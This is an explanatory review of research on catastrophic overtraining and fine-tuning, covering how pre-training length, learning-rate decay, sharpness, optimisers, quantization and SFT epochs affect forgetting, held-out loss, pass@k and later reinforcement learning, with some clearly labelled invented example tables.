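To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They trained each model in a separate run, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end. The longest run gave the 30-million-parameter model about 4,300 tokens per parameter, well beyond OLMo-1B's ratio.

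The researchers first tested how random changes affected the models by adding a small random number to every weight and measuring perplexity on web text again. The longer a model had trained, the more a given amount of noise raised its perplexity. At first, the improvement from more pre-training outweighed this growing fragility, so perplexity after the noise fell. Later the fragility outweighed the improvement and perplexity rose again, which gives a U-shaped curve.

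The following table uses invented numbers to show how this works. It assumes that doubling the size of a change quadruples the damage, which is roughly right for small changes.

| Pre-training tokens | Loss before any change | After a small change | After a change twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.68 |
| 20 billion | 3.45 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| 40 billion | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.55 |
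| 80 billion | 3.29 | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| 160 billion | 3.25 | 3.39 | 3.81 |

Someone who looks only at the base models would choose the one trained on 160 billion tokens. The best choice is 80 billion if the weights will change a little and 40 billion if they will change more. In Springer and colleagues' real curves, the lowest point also came at fewer tokens when the noise was stronger.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave similar curves. How far the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pre-training, so the models pre-trained for longer forgot more from a change of about the same size.

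In practice, developers adjust the learning rate for each model, and a longer-trained model might need only small changes to learn a new task. So Springer and colleagues also chose the rate that gave the best result on the new task for each model. Fine-tuning on four of the six tasks they highlight still led to worse perplexity on web text after enough pre-training. Those four were mathematics problems, Python code, film reviews and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on the new task itself eventually got worse on only two of the six, the sentence test and a question-sorting task.

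Whether longer pre-training does harm therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls. If it falls fast enough, the model improves on both old and new tasks. If it falls slowly, the model may keep improving on the new task while forgetting more of the old ones. A developer can also choose a rate below the best one, which protects old abilities but limits how well the model learns the new task.

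### A linear model of the damage

Springer and colleagues also show the race in a network simple enough to solve on paper. The network multiplies its input by two d × d matrices in turn, and is trained to make their product match a fixed target matrix. Earlier research had shown that such a network learns the target's features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, where the strength of each feature is a singular value of the target. Each unlearned feature of strength s adds s² to the loss.

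Now add random noise of variance v to every weight. The noise interacts with whatever the network has learned, so each learned feature adds 2dv × s to the expected loss. The effect of learning one more feature is therefore:

change in loss after noise = 2dv × s − s² = s × (2dv − s)

Learning a feature lowers the network's loss after the noise is added only if the feature's strength is greater than 2dv. Learning a weaker feature still lowers the loss of the unchanged network, but raises the loss of the noisy one. Since the network learns strong features first, everything it learns after the turning point increases its loss under noise.

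Suppose d is 3, the noise variance v is 1/3, and the target has features of strength 5, 3 and 1. Then 2dv is 2.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Expected loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 38 |
| 5 | 10 | 23 |
| 5 and 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 5, 3 and 1 | 0 | 21 |

(The constant 3 in the last column comes from multiplying the noise in one matrix by the noise in the other.) The network with the lowest loss has learned all three features, but the one that performs best under noise has learned only two.

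Springer and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning task has the same features as the old task but with different strengths. Fine-tuning leaves a feature at zero if the network never learned it in pre-training, but moves a learned feature to its new strength, which may be wrong for the old task. For example, a feature might have strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. If the network never learned the feature, the error on the old task is 1² = 1. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning moves the feature to 3 and the error on the old task becomes (3 − 1)² = 4.

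One remedy is to regularise by penalising movement away from the pre-trained model. With a penalty of strength λ, the feature ends up at (3 + λ) / (1 + λ) instead of 3.

| | Final strength | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned in pre-training | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Learned, no penalty | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Learned, λ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned, λ = 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

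With a penalty of 3, learning the feature in pre-training no longer harms the old task, but the network doesn't fully learn the new one. Springer and colleagues prove this trade-off in general for their network. They also prove that, without a penalty, catastrophic overtraining is inevitable if the two tasks differ enough.

The word "inevitable" applies to linear networks, not to language models. The theory explains only part of what happened to OLMo-1B. In the table, learning the feature always helps with the new task, where the error falls from 9 to 0 without a penalty. The theory can therefore account for the lower scores on science questions after instruction tuning, but not for the lower score on AlpacaEval, which tests the instruction-following that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

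### Sharpness and the falling learning rate

The experiments so far leave open why longer training makes a model more fragile. One candidate is sharpness, which describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for small changes at the end of pre-training:

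forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness

Here forgetting is the rise in pre-training loss, and sharpness is the curvature of that loss in the direction that the weights move. Suppose two base models have the same pre-training loss, and fine-tuning changes their weights identically, by a distance of 0.1. The loss rises by 0.1 nats in the model with a sharpness of 20 and by 0.3 nats in the model with a sharpness of 60.

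The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. If the loss is a valley with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot to the other side but end up closer to the bottom. With h = 25, the factor is −1.5, and every step takes them further away. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. Halving the learning rate raises the limit to 40.

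Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which is called decay, because smaller steps reach a lower loss. Decay also raises the limit, so sharpness can rise further. Language models are trained with more complicated update rules than plain gradient descent, so the exact limit does not apply to them, but the general pattern might.

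In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this pattern in the published checkpoints of five language models. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The most informative models were Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose dramatically when it began to fall. Starting at exactly that point, SmolLM3's checkpoints also forgot much more when fine-tuned.

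This is good evidence against the idea that more text alone makes models fragile, because both models kept processing new text throughout the flat period. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Developers often switch to better training text when they lower the learning rate, and the change in text might also affect how the model responds to fine-tuning.

The learning rate in fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different rates and compared them at the same SFT training loss. Models trained at a higher rate did worse on six tests of general ability. Training loss is therefore a poor guide here too, because two fine-tuned models can fit the new examples equally well while one has lost much more of its general ability.

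A model that takes larger steps changes more on the way to the same loss, because doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the change in the model's internal representations but lowers the loss by less than twice as much. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

Rofin and colleagues recommend using the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task. Their experiments can't show what that rate is, because they matched models by training loss and did not report performance on unseen examples of the new task.

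### Pre-training without decay

If learning rate decay makes models fragile, training without it should produce a base model that has a higher loss but fine-tunes better. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared a constant learning rate with three common decay schedules, which lowered the rate to either a tenth of its maximum or zero. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, trying a wide range of learning rates for each.

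In some experiments they added mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model trains on selected high-quality text. In others they pre-trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. The table compares the model without any decay with the best result in each column from any model with decay.

| Experiment | Held-out loss before SFT (nats) | Task score before SFT (points) | Task score after SFT (points) |
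|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six rows, the model trained without decay had a higher loss and a lower task score before fine-tuning, but a higher task score afterwards. A loss difference of 0.127 nats means a perplexity about 14% higher, so anyone choosing a base model by its loss would reject the one that fine-tunes better.

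The improvements after fine-tuning are small, though. In the first row, the constant rate beat the best model with decay by 0.3 points, while the best and worst models with decay differed by 0.9. The consistent result across six experiments is more convincing than any single result. The comparison is also somewhat strict, because the constant rate was compared with the best of several alternatives each time.

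Yano and colleagues also measured sharpness, as the average curvature over all directions. It was two to three times as high in models trained with learning-rate decay as in those trained without it. Sharper models did worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71 across only seven learning-rate schedules for the smaller model. The team recommends releasing models trained without decay for others to fine-tune. Averaging several checkpoints is another way to avoid decay.

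However, learning-rate decay alone cannot explain the results of Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments. Fragility rose steadily as the number of training tokens increased from 4 billion to 128 billion, even though every run ended with a learning rate of zero. If only the final rate mattered, the models should have been about equally fragile.

Decay could still be part of the cause. In a longer run with the same schedule, the model takes more steps at every low learning rate, so its sharpness has more time to rise after the limit goes up. This would fit both the small change while the rate stays high and the greater fragility when a long run ends in a long decay. Watts and colleagues' experiments are also consistent with this. For a small model trained on 192 billion tokens, they got the lowest loss by lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training, but the model forgot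 least when they lowered it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried. A cleaner test would vary the length of the constant phase and the number of decay steps separately.

Researchers also disagree about how much sharpness explains. Springer and colleagues found that an approximation based on sharpness worked for tiny changes but greatly underestimated how much real fine-tuning raised the loss. Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the damage. The two teams used different small models and fine-tuning data, so both could be right, but neither result supports using sharpness to forecast forgetting exactly.

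### Equal loss, different flatness

Researchers had linked flatness to downstream performance before anyone described catastrophic overtraining. In 2022, Liu, Xie, Li and Ma reported that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on downstream tasks, and that those in flatter regions of the loss landscape perform better. In one experiment, they kept training a model after its loss had stopped falling, and its downstream performance kept improving.

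Liu and colleagues' finding that more training helped seems to contradict Springer and colleagues' result. Springer and colleagues reply that pre-training on web text rarely reaches the point where the loss stops falling. Liu and colleagues explained that once the loss can't fall any further, the randomness in training slowly moves the weights to flatter regions. Training that is still lowering the loss may move them to sharper ones. In both cases, the flatter model adapts better.

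Watts and colleagues tried to make models flatter using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which does two calculations for each training step. The first finds a small change to the weights that would raise the loss as much as possible. The second works out how to lower the loss from the changed weights, and the optimiser applies this correction to the original weights. This trains the model to have a low loss throughout the neighbourhood of its weights, but takes about twice the usual compute.

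They compared pre-training with SAM and with AdamW, the standard rule for updating weights, in models of 20 million to 150 million parameters. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code to the same loss, the loss on web text rose by 0.5 nats for the model pre-trained with AdamW and by 0.1 for the one pre-trained with SAM. The difference grew with longer pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the AdamW models, with similar or slightly worse loss.

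SAM's models forgot less than AdamW's even when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same base loss. They made this comparison to check whether SAM just learns more slowly and so behaves like a shorter AdamW run. With AdamW, once the base loss had fallen to about 3.43 nats, lowering it further led to more forgetting on three of the datasets. With SAM, a lower base loss kept leading to better fine-tuned models. This could be one reason why perplexity ranked same-sized models so badly in Zeng and colleagues' comparison.

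A higher learning rate during pre-training also helped, even when it made the base loss worse. Using SAM only while the learning rate was falling kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the compute, instead of doubling it. Watts and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, once in the usual way and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower, 42.9 against 43.2. It then lost 31% less of its general ability than the usual version when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of instructions. According to the paper's conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting on a music dataset.

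Even without any attempt to control sharpness, the choice of update rule can produce a model that has lower pre-training loss but fine-tunes worse. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer rule that lowers pre-training loss faster, across nearly 600 pre-training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon had the lower pre-training loss at every amount of data, but with enough pre-training data, the AdamW models learned new tasks with less forgetting.

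The amount of data needed for this reversal depended on model size. For one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 in models with 600 million. Ten tokens per parameter is half the Chinchilla ratio, so the problem isn't limited to models with extremely long pre-training. But the experiment compares AdamW with Muon, so it doesn't show that a 600-million-parameter model gets worse beyond 10 tokens per parameter.

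Li, Gai and colleagues explain the reversal through the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. They take the gap between the correct token's score and the average incorrect score, and divide it by the spread (the standard deviation) of the incorrect scores. A model with a gap of 10 and a spread of 2 has a ratio of 5. A second model with a larger gap of 15 but a spread of 5 has a ratio of only 3. If random noise as large as the model's spread disturbs each score, their formula guarantees that on average at least 89% of the incorrect tokens stay below the correct one in the first model, and at least 75% in the second.

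In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little pre-training data and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot, which matches the results after fine-tuning. They also prove a similar reversal for a much simpler system that stores facts in one matrix, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW. The proof covers only the first step of training, but simulations of longer training showed the same trend.

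### Damage from quantization

Developers also change a model's weights when they quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so 0.137 might become 0.15. Quantization is a useful test of fragility because the model learns nothing new, so the damage can't come from a conflict between old and new tasks.

Watts and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization did much more damage to models with longer pre-training, as Kumar and colleagues had observed in 2024. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, quantization raised the loss by 0.14 nats with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. After the longest pre-training, the increase was two to three times as large with AdamW as with SAM. In the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, the SAM version lost 40% less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW version.

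Learning-rate decay also seems to matter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reported in 2025 that quantization errors grow when the learning rate falls, and Rofin and colleagues interpret this as another sign of rising sharpness. Watts and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay both reduced the damage.

This is perhaps the most practical result in this line of research for developers of small models. They overtrain and quantize for the same reason, to get a good model that is cheap to run, but overtraining makes quantization less effective. Comparing held-out losses before quantization would not show this, but measuring the loss again afterwards would. Unlike forgetting during fine-tuning, the damage doesn't depend on a learning rate chosen after pre-training.

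### Larger models and other kinds of post-training

Some research suggests that more pre-training makes models easier to adapt. *Neural Thickets* (2026) tests this with a method similar to Springer and colleagues' noise experiment, adding random changes to a model's weights and measuring the share of changed copies that are better at a given task. This share, which the paper calls the density of solutions, rises with the scale of pre-training. In large pre-trained models, it is high enough that trying random changes can compete with standard reinforcement learning methods for the same amount of computation.

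Both findings can be true, because one is about the average effect of a random change and the other is about the best changes. Suppose the effects of random changes are normally distributed, and in a small model they lower the score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1. About 2% of the changes then improve the model. In a larger model, they might lower the score by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and about 16% would be improvements. Fine-tuning searches for useful changes instead of making random ones, so a model that is more fragile on average might still be easier to improve. Greater scale can also mean larger models, not just longer training, so the two experiments do not measure quite the same thing.

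In other results, the effect looks mild. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports an experiment that also used Anthropic-HH. As pre-training got longer, the fine-tuned models' loss on unseen examples from that dataset kept falling, while their loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or got slightly worse. But in direct comparisons of answers, models fine-tuned from late checkpoints did about as well as one fine-tuned from the final checkpoint, so pre-training for too long would have wasted computation without making the chatbot noticeably worse.

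Theory doesn't settle the question either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of training, more pre-training data makes fine-tuning less sensitive to mislabeled examples. Springer and colleagues use a linear network to study a different outcome, how much of the old task the model retains, which is why their result seems to point the other way.

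The fine-tuning experiments that found harm used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the models were far smaller. Yano and colleagues' gains were larger at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion in ordinary pre-training, and Li, Gai and colleagues' reversal came sooner in larger models. Neither trend suggests that the problem disappears with size. But Springer and colleagues found no harm from longer pre-training in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, and none of these experiments tested models close to the size of the strongest ones.

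Almost all of this evidence also comes from supervised fine-tuning, while the strongest models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and Watts and colleagues list it among the open questions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) suggests that results from fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pre-training, at most 1% of the total. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability, but the same reinforcement learning then produced very different results.

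## Experiments in fine-tuning: when higher held-out loss comes with better answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a rising held-out loss is a much weaker warning than in pre-training. Developers often fine-tune on a few thousand examples for several epochs, so held-out loss can start rising very early, and the model's answers may keep improving long after that. In other cases, accuracy rises while the model loses something that would have shown up in the held-out loss.

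### One good answer among many

Held-out loss in SFT depends on the probability the model gives to one particular answer, although many other answers might be just as good. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" Half the held-out answers are "Canberra" and half are "The capital is Canberra". The table gives invented probabilities for two checkpoints of a model.

| | After one epoch | After many epochs |
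|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Other correct wordings | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Held-out loss per answer (nats) | 1.20 | 1.98 |
| Share of answers that are correct | 80% | 98% |

The later checkpoint has settled on one wording, so its loss is high whenever the held-out answer uses the other one. It is still the more useful checkpoint for anyone asking the question. But the loss would also have risen if the model had settled on the wrong answer, "The capital is Sydney", so a developer can't tell from the loss alone which has happened.

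According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with example answers when developing InstructGPT, its family of instruction-following models. Held-out loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but more epochs improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. OpenAI therefore chose its final supervised fine-tuned models by reward-model score.

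Overfitting did harm the reward model. When OpenAI changed the training procedure to prevent it, loss on unseen comparisons fell a lot and accuracy rose a lot. A reward model only has to pick the better of two answers, so differences in wording can't raise its loss in the same way.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. During training, they measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT grade the model's own answers for helpfulness. Perplexity and helpfulness rose together, as they also did for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Instead of relying on perplexity, the team picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. Only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from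 Stack Exchange, so perplexity may have risen partly because the model was adopting the style of the other 600.

Choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss can give a much worse model. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 15 epochs. After each epoch, it used a language model to compare the checkpoint's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 100 held-out instructions. The checkpoint that did best in these comparisons, from epoch 11, scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Selecting by held-out loss would apparently have picked a checkpoint that scored only 16.5%.

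### Overfitting on purpose

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this extreme form of overfitting "hyperfitting". Each model then used greedy decoding to continue the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, BBC News and a fiction collection. English speakers compared the continuations with the original texts.

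The table shows how often they preferred the model's version or judged the two equally good, for texts of 256 tokens. The perplexity figures are for the 32-token openings.

| Model | Preferred or equal, before | Preferred or equal, after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 34.3% | 245 | 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 45.2% | 34 | 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 42.9% | 36 | 389 |
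| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 52.4% | 29 | 255 |

After hyperfitting, all four models were much worse at predicting the texts, but they wrote much better continuations. The smallest model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model without hyperfitting.

Greedy decoding favors the hyperfitted model, though, because ordinary base models tend to repeat themselves under it. With sampling, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 38.5%, not far below the hyperfitted version's 42.9%. The test also covered only open-ended prose, where a continuation can be good without being correct.

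The hyperfitted models rarely copied their training passages. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a stretch of more than 10 tokens with the training data. When the researchers blocked the models from copying longer sequences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

One of the test texts shows where the high perplexity comes from. It contains the words "press coverage of Manchester City". After "Manchester", the ordinary Llama gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The hyperfitted one gave them 92.8% and 2.0%. The loss on "City" therefore rose from 1.56 to 3.91 nats, although "United" would have been a sensible continuation. The model did not learn this preference from the fiction passages, which contain neither "Manchester" nor "United". Training on them made it more confident in a preference it already had.

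Greater confidence alone would not change greedily decoded text, because the most probable token would stay the same. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to near-zero loss also teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens first, which they call "top-rank encouragement". A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 might still rank a bad token above it, but at 0.99 no other token can rank higher. Under this hypothesis, the model also learns to rank acceptable tokens first in new text.

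They present this as a hypothesis, but later work supports part of it. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports that hyperfitting reorders the candidate tokens, which a lower temperature can't do, and traces the effect to the model's final layer. Chance also affects which tokens rank first. When Carlsson and colleagues trained on the same passages in a different order, about 30% of the top predictions changed.

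### Repeating worked solutions

Overfitting can also help on tasks with right and wrong answers. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned models on long worked solutions, or chains of thought, mostly for mathematics, code and instruction following. Every run in the table below had 51,200 training steps with one example per step, using either many examples once each or fewer examples many times. The scores are average accuracies on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

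| Examples × epochs | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 × 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models did better when trained on 400 examples repeated 128 times than on 51,200 different examples seen once, even though the researchers had chosen the learning rates to suit the single-epoch runs. Held-out loss rose with the number of epochs, so choosing the models with the lowest loss would have meant choosing the worst ones in the table.

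The paper recommends a different stopping signal, the share of tokens in the training solutions that the model ranks first. For Olmo, this share was 75.7% after one epoch, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same point. The signal worked less well for the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, which did best when it ranked 96.1% of the training tokens first and had lost more than three points of accuracy by 99.9%. With a small model, it is probably safer to stop somewhat before full memorisation.

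Much of the improvement came from finishing. After one epoch, Olmo completed only 31% of its GPQA answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, and 43% of the completed answers were correct. After 16 epochs it completed 99%, of which 41% were correct. Its overall accuracy tripled, from 13% to 40%, but the answers it completed were no more accurate than before. (The comparison may be a little unfair to the longer-trained model, since the questions that the other one managed to finish were probably easier.)

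Held-out loss is a poor way to detect a model's failure to end its answers, because the end marker is only one token among thousands. If repetition mostly taught the models how to end a long solution, this would also help explain why training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Olmo scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems after 16 epochs on wrong solutions and 37.3% after 16 epochs on correct ones.

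Short training runs can also make SFT look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that a model fine-tuned on mathematics for one epoch improves little on other subjects. When the researchers trained for eight epochs, performance dipped and then recovered, which suggests that the earlier models were not trained for long enough. However, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks improved at first and then declined. The survey suggests that the choice of tasks may explain the difference.

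### Better with one attempt, worse with many

These results mostly concern how good a single answer is, but in best-of-N sampling only one of the attempts has to be good. When a program can check the answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The model had to give the answer without any working.

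| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

With one attempt per problem, the model got better in every epoch. With 256 attempts, it got worse in every epoch.

This could not happen on a single problem. If the model answers correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever p does. But over a set of problems, the model can gain on some and lose on others. For example, one model might be right 99% of the time on 60% of the problems and never right on the rest, while another is right 40% of the time on every problem.

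| | 99% on some, 0% on others | 40% on all |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| pass@10 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Two attempts are enough to reverse the order. The first model gains almost nothing from more attempts, because it keeps giving the same wrong answers to the problems it can't solve.

Held-out loss would have been a useful warning here. If a model's chance of a correct answer on the problems it practically never gets right is 1 in 10,000 (a chance of zero would make its loss infinite), its average loss per answer is 3.69 nats, compared with 0.92 for the model that is right 40% of the time. Each problem has only one correct answer, so giving that answer a very low probability is a real fault and not a matter of wording.

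Chen, Raventós and colleagues blame overconfidence. During training their model gave more and more probability to its favourite answer, but only a small portion of its most confident answers were right. They propose a different loss for each example, based on the chance of producing the correct answer at least once in N attempts:

loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With a larger N, the training signal fades once p is well above 1/N. For N = 256, an answer with a probability of 0.001 still has 88% of the effect on the weights that it would have under cross-entropy, but one with a probability of 0.05 has almost none. Training therefore concentrates on the problems that the model still gets wrong. Performance at a given number of attempts was best when N in training was close to that number, and a model trained with a large N did worse when it had only a few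 attempts.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that write out their reasoning. They fine-tuned two small models on mathematics for 10 epochs. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They also sampled 100 solutions to each of several school mathematics problems. As training went on, a model's accuracy on individual problems moved towards either 0% or 100%, much as in the imaginary example above.

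They express the effect as an upper limit on pass@k:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

Here m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the model's accuracy across problems. More training lowers m but raises v. The formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size. For the imaginary model that can't solve 40% of the problems, it gives a limit of 0.99 at ten attempts, but the true figure is 0.60.

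Their remedy is to average the weights of an early and a late checkpoint equally. The resulting model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied, but it lowered the accuracy of each attempt.

Pass@k does not always fall with more fine-tuning. When Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead of bare answers, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and was still 60.9% after five. Dang and colleagues saw no drop when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a large, general set of reasoning examples, although pass@k improved more slowly after the third epoch.

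Repetition also improved pass@k in the experiments with Olmo and Qwen, at least at first. The share of problems that Olmo solved in at least one attempt rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32. A model that rarely finishes its answers has a lot of room to improve on every measure. But between 16 and 32 epochs, that share fell from 70.9% to 61.6% for Qwen3 8B, while its average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. This looks like the early stage of the same problem.

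### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

For many reasoning models, SFT is only preparation for reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

The two imaginary models would make very different starting points. With eight attempts per problem, the model that is right 40% of the time gives a mix of right and wrong answers on about 98% of problems, while the more accurate model does so on only about 5%.

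Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well results after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) predict results after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Training for eight epochs on the same examples gave better SFT scores than training for two, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but led to a weaker final model.

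The table shows how well three measurements taken after SFT predicted the models' ranking by final accuracy. The models were trained on data from the same source but differed in the number of training examples and epochs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match between the rankings.

| Measured after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
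| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

So although held-out loss was a poor guide to answer quality straight after SFT, it predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better than accuracy did. This is probably because a model with a very high held-out loss gives very little probability to many reasonable solutions, and reinforcement learning needs those. Even so, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them in most of the experiments, both before and after reinforcement learning.

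Held-out loss doesn't help in choosing between SFT datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out text and some texts are easier to predict than others. Training loss has the same weakness. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares models trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with models trained on solutions from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek solutions gave a much lower training loss but significantly worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Kang and colleagues used pass@64 to choose between datasets. Its rank correlations with final accuracy were 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1.

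Other teams have found that SFT can go on too long. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), a model that looks for security flaws in code scored 9.1% lower after reinforcement learning when it started from the fifth epoch of SFT instead of the third. *SignalReasoner* (2026), a small model for the mathematics of wireless signals, uses an intermediate checkpoint because the last one's answer patterns were too rigid, although held-out loss had risen only from 0.684 to about 0.71. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model eventually collapsed when it started from epoch 1 or epoch 16. The researchers used epoch 8, even though epoch 16 had a higher pass@1.

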